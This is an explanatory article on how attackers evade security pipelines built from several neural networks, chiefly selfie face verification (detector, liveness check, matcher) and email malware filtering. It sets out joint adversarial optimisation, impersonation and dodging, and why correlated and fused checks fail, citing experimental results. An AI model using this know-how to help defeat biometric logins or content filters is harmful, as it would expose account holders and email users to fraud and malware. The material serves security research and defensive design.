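# Evasion of Security Systems Built from Several Neural Networks: Face Verification and Content Filtering

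## How several models make one security decision

Banks, phone makers, border agencies and email providers use neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, to help decide whom or what to let through. One decision often involves several networks. A face verification system checks whether the person at a camera is the person on record. To do this, it has to find a face in the picture, judge whether a live person is in front of the lens, and compare the face with a stored one. An email filter has to identify an attachment's file type before it can scan the file properly. Different models do these jobs, and ordinary rules turn their outputs into a yes or no.

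A pipeline is a set of models and rules that process one input and together produce one decision. Each model or rule is a stage. An attacker evades a pipeline by altering or faking the input to get a wrong decision. The difficulty depends on each model and on how the stages are combined. Even a stage that engineers add for safety can give an attacker a new target.

### The path of a selfie

When a customer logs in to a banking app with a selfie, the app checks whether the face matches the one the customer enrolled. This one-to-one comparison is called verification, whereas identification searches many faces to find a name for an unknown one. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2025) lists the usual steps, in order, as detection, alignment, feature extraction and matching. Many products also include a liveness check at some point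 in the process.

The camera supplies the input. An ordinary webcam captures only a grid of colour values, but some devices capture more. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, Face ID projects thousands of infrared dots onto the face, reads a depth map from them, and randomises the sequence of captures to make faking harder.

The face detector receives the whole picture and returns the position of any face in it, usually as a rectangle. *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes MTCNN, a widely used detector that is itself three networks in series, working from coarse to fine. The software first copies the picture at several sizes, so that a network with a small fixed window can find both large and small faces. The first network, P-Net, runs over all the copies and proposes candidate rectangles,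 and the software merges those that largely overlap. R-Net then rejects many of the false candidates that remain. O-Net produces the final rectangle and the positions of the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth.

The system uses three networks to save computing time. In the designers' timings, 300 runs of P-Net took 0.031 seconds and 300 runs of O-Net took 1.347 seconds, more than forty times as long. P-Net therefore scans the whole picture, and O-Net processes only the regions the earlier networks have not rejected.

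Zhang and colleagues trained the networks to tell faces from background, correct the rectangle, and place the landmarks. For the first task, a patch counted as a face if its overlap with a hand-labelled face (the shared area divided by the combined area) was above 0.65, and as background if it was below 0.3. They collected R-Net's training patches by running P-Net on photographs, and O-Net's by running both earlier networks. Each later network was therefore trained only on patches that the earlier ones had let through.

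The next steps, cropping and alignment, are mostly geometry. Software cuts out the rectangle around the face, rotates it so that the eyes are level, and resizes it to the dimensions the matcher requires. Kilany and Mahfouz report that careful alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known matcher, from 98.87% to 99.63% on a standard test, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

The liveness check takes an image or a short video and scores how likely it is that a live person is in front of the camera. Researchers also call it face anti-spoofing or presentation attack detection. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Learning for Face Anti-Spoofing* that most researchers train it to classify inputs as live or fake. CelebA-Spoof, a public dataset for this task, contains 156,384 live images and 469,153 fakes from 10,177 people. The fakes are presentation attacks, in which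 a photo, screen or mask is shown to a real camera, rather than injection attacks, which replace the camera's output.

Yu and colleagues warn that a network trained only on live-or-fake labels may learn an incidental clue, such as the visible edge of a screen, instead of anything about skin or shape. Some researchers therefore also train the network to estimate depth at each point of the image, since a printed photo is flat, unlike a face. Commercial products can also have the user take part in the check. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes one such service in *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*. The user moves their face into an oval and holds still while the screen shows a series of coloured lights. The service returns a confidence score from 0 to 100 and, as AWS explains elsewhere, a selfie frame that the customer's software can use for face matching.

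The face matcher receives the aligned crop and returns a list of numbers, called an embedding. It is trained to produce similar embeddings for two pictures of one person and different embeddings for pictures of two people. FaceNet was trained on sets of three photos, two of one person and one of somebody else, to bring the embeddings of the matching pair closer together and move the third farther away. According to Kilany and Mahfouz, its training set had 200 million images of 8 million people. The system measures the distance between the new embedding and the enrolled one because the customers were not in the training data, so the matcher cannot pick a name from a fixed list.

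That training does not cover whether the face is alive. A sharp photograph of the customer should give much the same numbers as the customer does, which is why there is a separate liveness check. Apple divides the work in the same way. Its *Facial matching security* describes matching networks developed using more than a billion images, and an additional network trained to resist photos and masks.

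The last step is a rule, not a model: the system declares a match if the distance is below a threshold. A stricter threshold admits fewer strangers (false matches) but rejects more genuine customers (false non-matches). *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. It also requires a liveness check for face recognition. The false match rate covers only impostors who make no effort to look like someone else, and NIST gives the omission of active impersonation as one reason not to rely on that rate alone.

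Put together, the login accepts an input $x$ only if

$$D(x)\ge t_D \quad\text{and}\quad L(x)\ge t_L \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert f(A(x))-e\rVert\le t_M .$$

Here $D$ is the detector's confidence that there is a face, $L$ is the liveness score, $A$ is cropping and alignment, $f$ is the matcher, $e$ is the enrolled list of numbers, and each $t$ is a threshold. An impostor must meet all three conditions in one attempt.

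### The path of an email attachment

Content filters have much the same structure. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how large email services scan attachments. A fast signature check first compares the file with obvious features of known malware. If it finds no match, a router identifies the file's type and sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs. The scanner examines the file slowly and carefully, and the service then blocks or delivers the attachment.

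A service that handles billions of emails a day cannot run its most advanced scanners on every file, so stages that need less computation run first, as in MTCNN. This design adds a router, which decides which later model will examine a file but does not judge whether the file is harmful. Gmail's routers include a neural network. A scanner is useful only if the router sends it the right files.

### Series, parallel and routing

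In a series with a veto, the input passes through the stages in order, and any stage can stop it. The selfie login above works this way. AWS recommends this arrangement for its own liveness service. The customer's software compares the liveness score with a set threshold, asks the user to try again if the score is low, and continues only if it is high. Yu and colleagues note that the serial scheme keeps fakes from reaching the matcher.

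In a parallel arrangement, several models process the same input, and a rule combines their outputs by a vote or a joint score. A strong result from one model can then make up for a weak result from another. Suppose the rule averages a match score and a liveness score and accepts any average above 0.6. An input with a match score of 0.9 and a liveness score of 0.4 is accepted because the average is 0.65, although a veto on liveness scores below 0.5 would have stopped it. Averaging helps genuine users in bad light, but it also helps an attacker who can get a high score from only one of the two models.

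Routing sends each input to one or a few of many later models. The others never process it, so their quality doesn't affect the decision about it.

Real systems mix these forms. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026) presents a check for video calls and webcams that has two branches. One scores every frame for traces of a deepfake, and the other asks the user for random actions and verifies them. The branches run in parallel, and a final module combines their results. However, the user must complete every action in time, and a single high-confidence detection of a deepfake trace permanently fails the session. The system therefore uses a joint score with vetoes, so knowing only that it "fuses" its scores is not enough to tell what an attacker needs.

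### When a stage finds nothing

A face detector sometimes returns no face. The room may be dark, the customer may have moved, or someone may have deliberately prevented detection. Developers have made different choices about what the system does next.

When a system finds no face, the cautious choice is to refuse. DeepFace, an open-source library for face comparison, stops with an error in this case, as a copy of its code on Hugging Face shows. A programmer can switch the error off, and the comments in the code suggest doing so for low-resolution images. A system can also guess where the face is. When MTCNN found no face in 13 pictures of a facial landmark test, Zhang and colleagues cut out the middle of each picture and gave that to O-Net. This was sensible for a benchmark in which every picture contains a face, but it would be a poor way to control a locked door.

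Some security systems go further than refusal and raise a "no face" alarm when an image has no usable face. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki (2023), in *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components*, contrast these with surveillance systems, which mostly have no such alarm because people in a street don't have to look at the camera. In surveillance systems, an undetected face produces no record.

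In the email filter, a file moves on if the signature check finds nothing, and the service delivers it if the scanner finds nothing either. A login, by contrast, refuses access until its stages find what they require. A stage can also be skipped entirely. UNICEF's workflow for finding duplicate faces among photographs treats the liveness check as optional and leaves it off by default, partly because still photos can't show blinking. UNICEF also warns that detection mistakes affect every later step.

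### Adversarial examples

An attacker can hold up a mask, but can also alter an input in ways aimed at the model itself. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed on purpose so that a model misjudges it. Singh and colleagues write the attacker's problem as

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathbb{S}}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y_{adv}).$$

The attacker changes the original input $x$ by $\delta$ to try to make a model with parameters $\theta$ give the answer $y_{adv}$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ gets smaller as the model's answer gets closer to $y_{adv}$. Training a network uses the same kind of search, except that the developer adjusts the parameters and keeps the examples fixed, while the attacker adjusts the input to a fixed model.

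The set $\mathbb{S}$ contains the changes that the attacker may make, which are quite different for faces and files. For a photograph, it might contain only changes too faint for a person to notice, or only changes confined to a pair of glasses. Nasr and colleagues point out that changes to malware don't need to escape human notice. The attacker may change any number of bytes as long as the file still does its harm.

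How well the search for an adversarial example goes depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In the white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate how each small change to the input affects the output, then use those calculations to choose changes that bring the output closer to the desired result. In the black-box setting, the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. The attacker can either send inputs to the real system and learn from its responses, or develop the example on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. An example that works on both is said to transfer. Transfer happens often enough to be a practical threat, but an example can also fit the substitute so closely that it fails on every other model.

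The formula includes only one model, but a pipeline has several, with different training and thresholds. Fooling one of them may not change the final decision.

### Impersonation and dodging

Whether an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's goal. The goal may be impersonation, which means being accepted as somebody else, or dodging, which means avoiding being found or recognised. Papers also call dodging evasion or obfuscation. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) gives two examples of impersonation: a person unlocks another's laptop, and a person deceives the police by making cameras in distant places register the same person at once. Some people dodge to protect their privacy from excessive surveillance, and some of the research on dodging has this aim.

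Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, state the two goals as separate losses for the attacker to make small. In slightly simplified notation, with $x_s$ a picture of the attacker, $x_t$ a picture of the victim, $x_{adv}$ the altered picture and every embedding scaled to the same length, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{imp}=\lVert f(x_{adv})-f(x_t)\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{dodge}=-\lVert f(x_{adv})-f(x_s)\rVert^2 .$$

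The first pulls the altered picture towards the victim. The second pushes it away from the attacker, in no particular direction.

A face matcher can accept one picture as two different people. Its threshold sets a region around each enrolled face within which a picture counts as a match, and two of these regions can overlap. Zhou and colleagues found that most pictures that earlier methods had made for impersonation, and that succeeded at it on an unseen model, still failed at dodging, which means the model also matched them to the attacker. These pictures were just inside the victim's region and still inside the attacker's. Someone who gets into a victim's account this way might remain recognisable in the footage.

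The number of stages also affects the two goals differently. The login accepts an input only if every stage passes it, so an impersonator must get past the detector, the liveness check and the matcher with the same input. Each extra check adds a condition, and the conditions can conflict. Singh and colleagues observe that a larger alteration to the face gives the attacker more influence over the matcher, but may also prevent the detector from finding the face, in which case the attempt fails before the input reaches the matcher.

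The reverse is true of a camera that searches a crowd for wanted people. It raises an alarm only if the detector finds the face and the matcher then recognises it, so a dodger needs to defeat only one of them. Each extra stage that must succeed before the alarm sounds gives the dodger another chance, unless the system also reacts when a stage fails. If it raises an alarm when it finds no face, hiding from the detector does not help, and the dodger has the harder task of being detected but not recognised.

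The same reasoning applies to malware, although it does not fit neatly under either name. If every attachment goes to several scanners and any one of them can block it, the sender must get past them all, as an impersonator must. If a router sends the file to a single scanner, detection requires both the router and the scanner to be right, so a mistake by either may let the malware through. Whether an added stage helps the defender therefore depends on which outcome requires all the stages to agree.

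Researchers were slow to study how several models make one decision, because most attack studies examined one model at a time. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners from European start-ups. Six described several uses of machine learning within a pipeline, or several pipelines, and one said that "the models are chained one after the other". The sample was small and drawn only from small firms, but Bieringer and colleagues made the contrast between these descriptions and the research literature one of their two main findings.

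Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* that much work on attacking face matchers starts from pictures that are already cropped and aligned. They gave the attacker the same matcher as the target system and varied only the face detector that did the cropping. When attack and target shared a detector, one dodging method succeeded every time. When the detectors differed, its success rate fell as low as 22%, though it stayed above 90% for many pairs.

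## How the chance of getting through changes with each added check

Engineers add checks because an attack that beats one model may fail against the next. Suppose a liveness check and a face matcher each wrongly pass 10% of attack inputs. The chance of passing both is 1%, a tenth of the chance of passing one, only if the matcher stops the inputs that fooled the liveness check as often as it stops other attack inputs.

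### Two checks on one input

Let $p_1$ be the share of attack inputs that get past the first check, and $p_2$ the share that get past the second. The share that get past both is

$$P=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)} .$$

$\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures on the same input. It is zero if the failures are unrelated, positive if inputs that fool one check are more likely to fool the other, and negative if they are less likely to. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply the formula to safeguards around language models, but it holds for any two yes-or-no checks because it rearranges the definition of correlation. The covariance of the two failures is $P-p_1p_2$, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations, $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$, gives $\rho$.

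If both checks pass 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09 and the results are as follows.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Attacks that pass both checks | Share of the first check's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A positive correlation makes the second check less useful than the multiplication suggests, but the check still stops every attack that fools only the first one. At $\rho=0.5$, it cuts successful attacks by almost half. A designer who had assumed independence would expect 1% of attacks to succeed, when the actual rate is 5.5%.

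Correlations are hard to compare between pairs of checks. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, $\rho$ can reach 1 only if both checks let through the same share of attacks. If one check lets through 10% and the other 30%, at most 10% can get through both, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.51. The weaker check then adds nothing, although the same correlation between two equally good checks would still leave a useful gain from using both.

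The formula also requires both rates to be measured on the same inputs. If a tester builds one set of attacks against the liveness check and another against the matcher, the two success rates show that each model can be beaten but not how often a single input beats both. A stage that crops or rewrites its input also changes what the later stages receive, so a pipeline can be harder or easier to evade than the formula predicts.

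### Where the correlation comes from

Software engineers met this problem when they built systems from several versions of one program, hoping that the versions would contain different faults. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same demand once in a million. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) describes claims of independence as "rarely (if ever) correct". In experiments, the failures of different versions were quite strongly correlated, though several versions together were still much more reliable on average than one.

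Keeping the developers apart does not remove the correlation, because some inputs are hard for everybody's program. Littlewood and Strigini work this out for two intrusion detectors, programs that watch for attacks on a computer network. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that detector A misses a particular attack $x$, let $\theta_B(x)$ be the same for detector B, and let $P(x)$ be how often attackers use $x$. Suppose that for any given attack the two detectors do fail independently. Then

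$$P(\text{both miss})=\sum_x P(x)\,\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)=Q_AQ_B+\operatorname{cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B),$$

where $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the same attacks are difficult for both detectors.

Differences in how skilled attacks are can greatly raise the chance of getting past two detectors, even when neither detector influences the other. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and each detector misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are skilled and each detector misses 82% of them. Each detector then misses 10% of all attacks. If their misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss 0.04% of the crude attacks and 67% of the skilled ones, which comes to 6.8% of all attacks. If their misses were independent across all attacks, the figure would be 1%. The correlation between their misses is 0.64.

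Differences between detectors can also help the defender. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of attack. Detector A misses 19% of one kind and 1% of the other, and detector B has the opposite pattern. Each still misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind, only 0.19% of attacks get past both, compared with 1% if their misses were independent overall. Littlewood and Strigini call it "tailored diversity" when designers choose each layer to be strong against the attacks most likely to get through the others. This requires more than having different teams write the parts, because the designers have to know each part's weaknesses.

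The miss rates for each kind of attack also set an upper limit on the joint miss rate, whatever the correlation between the detectors. For any one kind, the two detectors cannot both miss more often than the better one misses. In the last example, the joint miss rate is therefore at most 1%, whereas the overall averages alone would allow up to 10%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want testers to report results by type of attack, and complain that most published tests of intrusion detectors gave only averages.

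The analysis so far assumes a fixed mix of attacks, $P(x)$, but an adversary can change it. If every attacker in the first example switched to the skilled attack, the joint miss rate would rise from 6.8% to 67% without any change to the detectors. An attacker needs only one attack that reliably beats both checks, however rare it was in the test data. Independence is therefore harder to assume in security than in ordinary engineering, where nobody is searching for inputs that make the parts fail together.

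Attackers look for something the parts have in common. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system. Guessing a different password for each server takes about 13 times the work of breaking into one, but an attacker who finds a back door in software that all of them run can break into the rest with hardly any extra work. Because both kinds of case are real, Littlewood and Strigini reasonably disagree with the security specialists who have argued from the second kind that redundancy is useless against deliberate attack. How much protection a copy or a second model adds depends on the threat.

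### What added checks cost

Each check also refuses some legitimate users. If a liveness check wrongly rejects 3% of customers and a matcher wrongly rejects 2%, and these errors are independent, the share of customers whom at least one of them rejects is

$$1-(0.97\times0.98)=4.94\%.$$

A third check with a 2% error rate would bring the total to 6.8%. Positive correlation between the checks lowers the total. For example, if everyone the matcher rejects has already failed the liveness check because they are sitting in a dark room, the two checks together reject only 3%, compared with 5% if there is no overlap.

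Those limits assume that each check behaves in the pipeline as it did alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed assembled seven safeguards around a language model and measured a false refusal rate of 83%. Combining the rates they had measured for each safeguard separately gave an estimate of only 60%.

A company can keep the total rate of false rejections down by loosening every check. To hold that rate at 2% with two independent and equally strict checks, each can wrongly reject only about 1%. The looser thresholds let more attacks through, which raises both $p_1$ and $p_2$ and removes some of the benefit of the second check. A fair comparison between one check and two therefore has to hold the total rate of false rejections fixed.

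For dodging, where defeating one required stage is enough, the calculation runs the other way. If a dodger can defeat each of three stages 10% of the time, independently, the chance that the system fails is

$$1-0.9^3=27.1\%,$$

compared with 10% for a single stage. Correlation changes sides too. If the same disguises defeat all three stages, the failure rate stays at 10%, so a shared weakness that would be a serious problem for a login does less harm here than three separate ones.

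### Vetoes and combined scores

In the calculations so far, an impostor's input had to pass each check separately. If the system averages the scores instead, a high match score can make up for a low liveness score. With a threshold of 0.60 and a match score of 0.95, a liveness score of 0.25 is enough. A photograph of the victim is likely to get a high match score, so averaging lowers the liveness score needed for the kind of input the liveness check is meant to reject.

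Multiplying the scores penalizes an uneven pair more than averaging does. A fake with a match score of 0.95 and a liveness score of 0.30 averages 0.625 and passes, but the product of its scores is 0.285. A product rule with a threshold of 0.36, the product of two scores of 0.60, would reject it.

Researchers who combine biometric traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, often use a likelihood ratio instead. The system asks for both traits, obtains a match score for each, and computes

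$$z=\frac{p(s_1\mid G)\,p(s_2\mid G)}{p(s_1\mid I)\,p(s_2\mid I)},$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores, $G$ stands for genuine users and $I$ for impostors. It accepts the user if $z$ is high enough. With the right probabilities this rule makes the fewest errors. But developers usually estimate the impostor probabilities from people who present their own face and their own finger, and such people almost never get a high score on either.

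Suppose 30% of genuine users get a face score in some high range, but only one ordinary impostor in 10,000 does. A face score in that range multiplies $z$ by 3,000. An attacker with a good fake of the victim's face then presents his own finger and gets a fingerprint score that 50% of impostors get but only 1% of genuine users do, which divides $z$ by 50. The result is still 60 to 1 in favour of a genuine user.

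### When faking one trait was enough

In *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (2010), Rodrigues, Kamat and Govindaraju argued that each trait added to a combined biometric system also adds places to attack, and that faking only some of the traits may be enough to get in. They tested a system that combined face and fingerprint, and its rate of false acceptances rose dramatically when an attacker faked either one. Many researchers had believed that an attacker would have to fake every trait.

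Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009), in *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, tested a similar system on "virtual" people, made by pairing faces from one public dataset with fingerprints from another. They trained the combination rules on 40 of these people, tested them on 60, and repeated the procedure ten times. They simulated each attack by entering a genuine picture of the victim's face with an impostor's fingerprint, without making a physical fake. With the threshold set to admit 0.1% of ordinary impostors, the likelihood ratio rule accepted 42.99% of these attacks.

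They tried two remedies, both of which also appear in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009), by Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju. One uses hand-written rules in fuzzy logic, which works with degrees such as "fairly high" rather than sharp cut-offs. The other keeps the likelihood ratio but now assumes that 1% of impostors try to fake something, that fake faces succeed more often than fake fingerprints, and that a successful fake scores exactly as the real trait would. With the values that Ling and colleagues chose, about 0.4% of impostors then have a convincing face and the wrong finger, which cuts the ratio in the example above from 60 to less than 5. In their test, the fuzzy rules accepted 4.71% of the attacks and the extended likelihood ratio accepted 4.33%, about a tenth of the original figure.

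Both the alarming result and the remedy depend on assuming that the fake is perfect. *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments with actual fakes. They confirmed that faking one trait can be enough to get through, but also showed that assuming a perfect fake can be too pessimistic.

*Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (Akhtar, 2012), a doctoral thesis from the same research group, tested systems that had no liveness check. The group made fake fingerprints with the owners' cooperation, which yields better copies than most thieves could get, and used photographs as fake faces. In one test, Akhtar combined the scores in a weighted sum, with a threshold meant to admit 1% of ordinary impostors. The table gives the share of attacks that the system accepted with the most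 effective fingerprint fakes, and with a less effective set of fake fingerprints and photographs.

| What the attacker faked | More effective fakes | Less effective fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint only | 64.91% | 19.40% |
| Face only | 2.17% | 0.98% |
| Both | 67.83% | 18.52% |

The fingerprint matcher was much more accurate than the face matcher, so the combined score depended mostly on it. An attacker who could fake the fingerprint gained almost nothing by faking the face as well. If fingerprint fakes were assumed to be perfect, the predicted acceptance rates would have been 95% and 96%, too high in the first column and far too high in the second. The same assumption was more accurate for faces, at least when the photograph resembled the enrolled picture.

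The extended likelihood ratio performed about as poorly as the ordinary one against the better fingerprint fakes, accepting 64.68% of them compared with 64.94%. Akhtar attributes this to the rule's assumption that fakes are perfect, which the actual fakes were not. Its settings may also have contributed, since they assume that successful fingerprint fakes are rarer than successful face fakes.

A second trait still helps. Akhtar found that an attacker who faked both traits was less likely to get past the combined system than past either matcher alone. But with one rule and a threshold that had admitted no ordinary impostors in training, 55% of attempts with both traits faked still got in. Akhtar also describes a simpler remedy from earlier work on face, fingerprint and iris, which is to set the threshold by the acceptance rate for fakes instead of the rate for ordinary impostors. This admits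 fewer fakes but turns away more genuine users.

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, replaced the perfect fake with a range of imperfect ones. They simulate a fake's score as

$$S_F=\alpha S_G+(1-\alpha)S_I,$$

a blend of a genuine user's score $S_G$ and an ordinary impostor's score $S_I$. The weight $\alpha$ varies at random between 0 and 1 and tends to be higher for better fakes. A designer can fit its distribution to known fakes and train a combination rule on the simulated scores, without making any fakes for the new system.

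They then compared ten rules on newer collections of actual fakes, each set to reject 2% of genuine users. Six of the rules are shown here.

| Rule | Ordinary impostors accepted | Fake fingerprints accepted | Fake faces accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Product of scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Both scores above one threshold (veto) | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
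| Extended likelihood ratio | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Classifier trained on simulated fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

The table shows averages over 25 runs. Results varied so much between runs that small differences between the averages mean little. The trained classifier accepted the fewest fake fingerprints but the most fake faces of any rule. Across both kinds of attack and ordinary impostors combined, plain multiplication did best against the real fakes. The classifier did best only against the stronger fakes that Biggio and colleagues simulated.

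Surprisingly, the veto accepted more than half of the fake fingerprints and was the only rule to admit more than a few ordinary impostors. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to false rejections. A genuine user has to do well on both traits, so the designer must lower the threshold a long way to keep false rejections at 2%, which lets in more attackers. Their veto also used one threshold for both matchers, although the fingerprint matcher was more accurate. A system with a separate threshold for each stage, like the selfie login, could keep the better matcher strict and loosen only the other, so the result is stronger evidence against this particular veto than against vetoes in general.

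## One face image that must pass several models

In the tests that combined a face with a fingerprint, the attacker presented two separate samples and could improve the fake finger without changing the fake face. In a selfie login, the detector, the liveness check and the matcher all use the same picture, so any pixel the attacker changes to fool one of them also changes the input to the others.

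### Where the conditions conflict

A detector responds to features that faces share, such as two eyes above a nose and a mouth, while a matcher responds to features that differ between people. A liveness check responds to signs of a fake, such as the texture of paper or the edge of a screen. An impersonator therefore has to change the details that identify a person, keep the general look of a face, and add nothing that looks artificial.

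A larger change to the image helps fool the matcher but can keep the detector from finding the face. Singh and colleagues tested this by adding patterns shaped like eyeglass frames to photographs. They note that a larger pattern also takes less computation to find.

The liveness check poses a similar problem for the attacker. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* that pictures altered to fool a matcher often look quite unlike pictures of live faces. The liveness check can then reject them before they reach the matcher.

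Some of the attacker's aims are compatible, since making an image pass a liveness check can also help it escape a human reviewer's notice. In an earlier version of that paper, under the same title, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that altered pictures scored better on two standard measures of image quality when the search also had to satisfy a liveness model. They explain that liveness models penalise visible flaws, so a search that avoids the penalty also avoids many of the flaws.

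### The joint objective

To attack several stages at once, the attacker gives each stage its own loss and adds them up:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathbb{S}}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal{L}_k(x+\delta).$$

Here $K$ is the number of stages, $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the loss for stage $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that loss. As before, $\mathbb{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make.

The sum of the losses only approximates the attacker's goal, because the login requires every stage to pass. If each loss is scaled so that a stage passes when its loss is below 1, a picture with losses of 0.1 and 1.2 fails even though its total of 1.3 is lower than the 1.8 of a picture that passes with two losses of 0.9. A search that only minimises the total would select the picture that fails.

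The search itself can also go wrong. It proceeds in small steps, and at each step the attacker calculates a gradient for each model, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. Moving the pixels against a model's gradient lowers that model's loss. With two models whose gradients are $g_1$ and $g_2$, a small step of size $\eta$ against the weighted sum $w_1g_1+w_2g_2$ changes the losses by about

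$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_1\approx-\eta\,(w_1\lVert g_1\rVert^2+w_2\,g_1\cdot g_2),\qquad \Delta\mathcal{L}_2\approx-\eta\,(w_2\lVert g_2\rVert^2+w_1\,g_1\cdot g_2).$$

The product $g_1\cdot g_2$ is positive if the same pixel changes tend to help with both models, and negative if changes that help with one tend to hurt with the other.

Suppose the matcher's gradient has length 10, the liveness model's has length 1, and the two are mildly opposed, with $g_1\cdot g_2=-3$. With equal weights of 1 and step size $\eta$, each step lowers the matcher's loss by $97\eta$ and raises the liveness loss by $2\eta$. The total loss falls even though the liveness model rates the picture as less and less live. If the attacker raises the liveness weight to 10, each step lowers the matcher's loss by $70\eta$ and the liveness loss by $7\eta$.

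Changing the weights can therefore correct for gradients of unequal size, but it helps less when the gradients point in opposing directions. If two gradients of equal length point in nearly opposite directions (cosine −0.9), each loss falls at a tenth of the rate it would fall alone. The attacker may then reach the limit on the size of the change before the image passes both models. If the gradients are exactly opposed, every small step that lowers one loss raises the other.

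An attacker who cannot calculate the real models' gradients needs a substitute for each model, and the same finished image must also fool the real model at every stage.

### A detector and a matcher

Singh and colleagues gave their attacker full access to a small system made of the MTCNN detector and a matcher with 99.37% accuracy on its own test. For each kind of attack, they used five photographs of each of five people and ran the search three times to allow for its randomness.

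Their detector loss covers the places where P-Net, MTCNN's first network, found a face in the original photograph, and it rises as the probability of a face there falls. The search ignored MTCNN's two later networks. For dodging, they used two versions. One keeps the face detectable to avoid a "no face" alarm, and the other hides it from the detector as well. The table shows the range of P-Net's average face probability across the five people.

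| Attacker's aim | Frames | Original photograph | Ordinary pattern | Pattern optimised for both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Large | 0.78–0.93 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Dodging, face still detectable | Large | 0.71–0.89 | 0.47–0.54 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Dodging, face hidden | Thin | 0.74–0.87 | 0.66–0.82 | 0.39–0.55 |

For impersonation, ordinary large frames lowered the face probability enough that the detector missed the face. The optimised frames were just as large, but P-Net's face probability was higher with them than without them for all five people. The pattern's size alone therefore did not cause the conflict, since the detector could still find a face when a suitable pattern covered much of it.

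The attacker had to include both models in the search to get this result. When Singh and colleagues optimised patterns against the detector or the matcher alone, the patterns always fooled that model, but fewer than half also fooled the other.

The joint impersonation attack succeeded against the whole system every time for four of the people and at a rate of 0.67 for the fifth. Singh and colleagues don't explain the failures. They write that all the pictures became detectable and that the matcher accepted every impersonation, which seems inconsistent with a rate of 0.67. The fifth person's face probability varied much more than the others', so the detector may have missed the face in some runs.

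Five people are far too few to estimate a success rate for the public, and few real attackers have full access to both models. Still, the experiment shows that one picture can pass both a detector and a matcher, even though their requirements seem to conflict.

### A liveness check and a matcher

The 2025 experiment by Zhou and colleagues is much larger and closer to a real attacker's position. They drew 1,000 pairs of pictures from OULU-NPU, a public dataset of live faces and fakes recorded on mobile phones. Each pair had a fake of one person, such as a photographed print or screen, and a live picture of somebody else. The attacker altered the fake to try to get it accepted as a live picture of the other person. A good liveness check would reject the unaltered fake, so the attacker had to remove existing signs of a fake as well as avoid adding new ones.

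They built the altered pictures using one matcher and tested them on three others. They also used two liveness models, only one of which their joint attack had used in its search. They compared this attack with eight earlier methods that target only the matcher. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the share of matcher-fooling pictures that the liveness check stopped.

| Attacker | Pictures that fool the matcher | Pictures that pass both models | Stopped by the liveness check |
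|---|---|---|---|
| Aims only at the matcher | 21–44% | 0.5–1.5% | 94–99% |
| Aims at both, has the liveness model | 56–61% | 53–59% | 3–4% |
| Aims at both, liveness model unseen | 56–61% | 27–29% | 52–53% |

The liveness check was very effective against an attacker who ignored it, but almost useless against one who had a copy of it. When the attacker had only a different liveness model to work with, the check stopped about half of the pictures that would otherwise have got through. A figure for how much protection a liveness check adds therefore means little without a description of the attacker.

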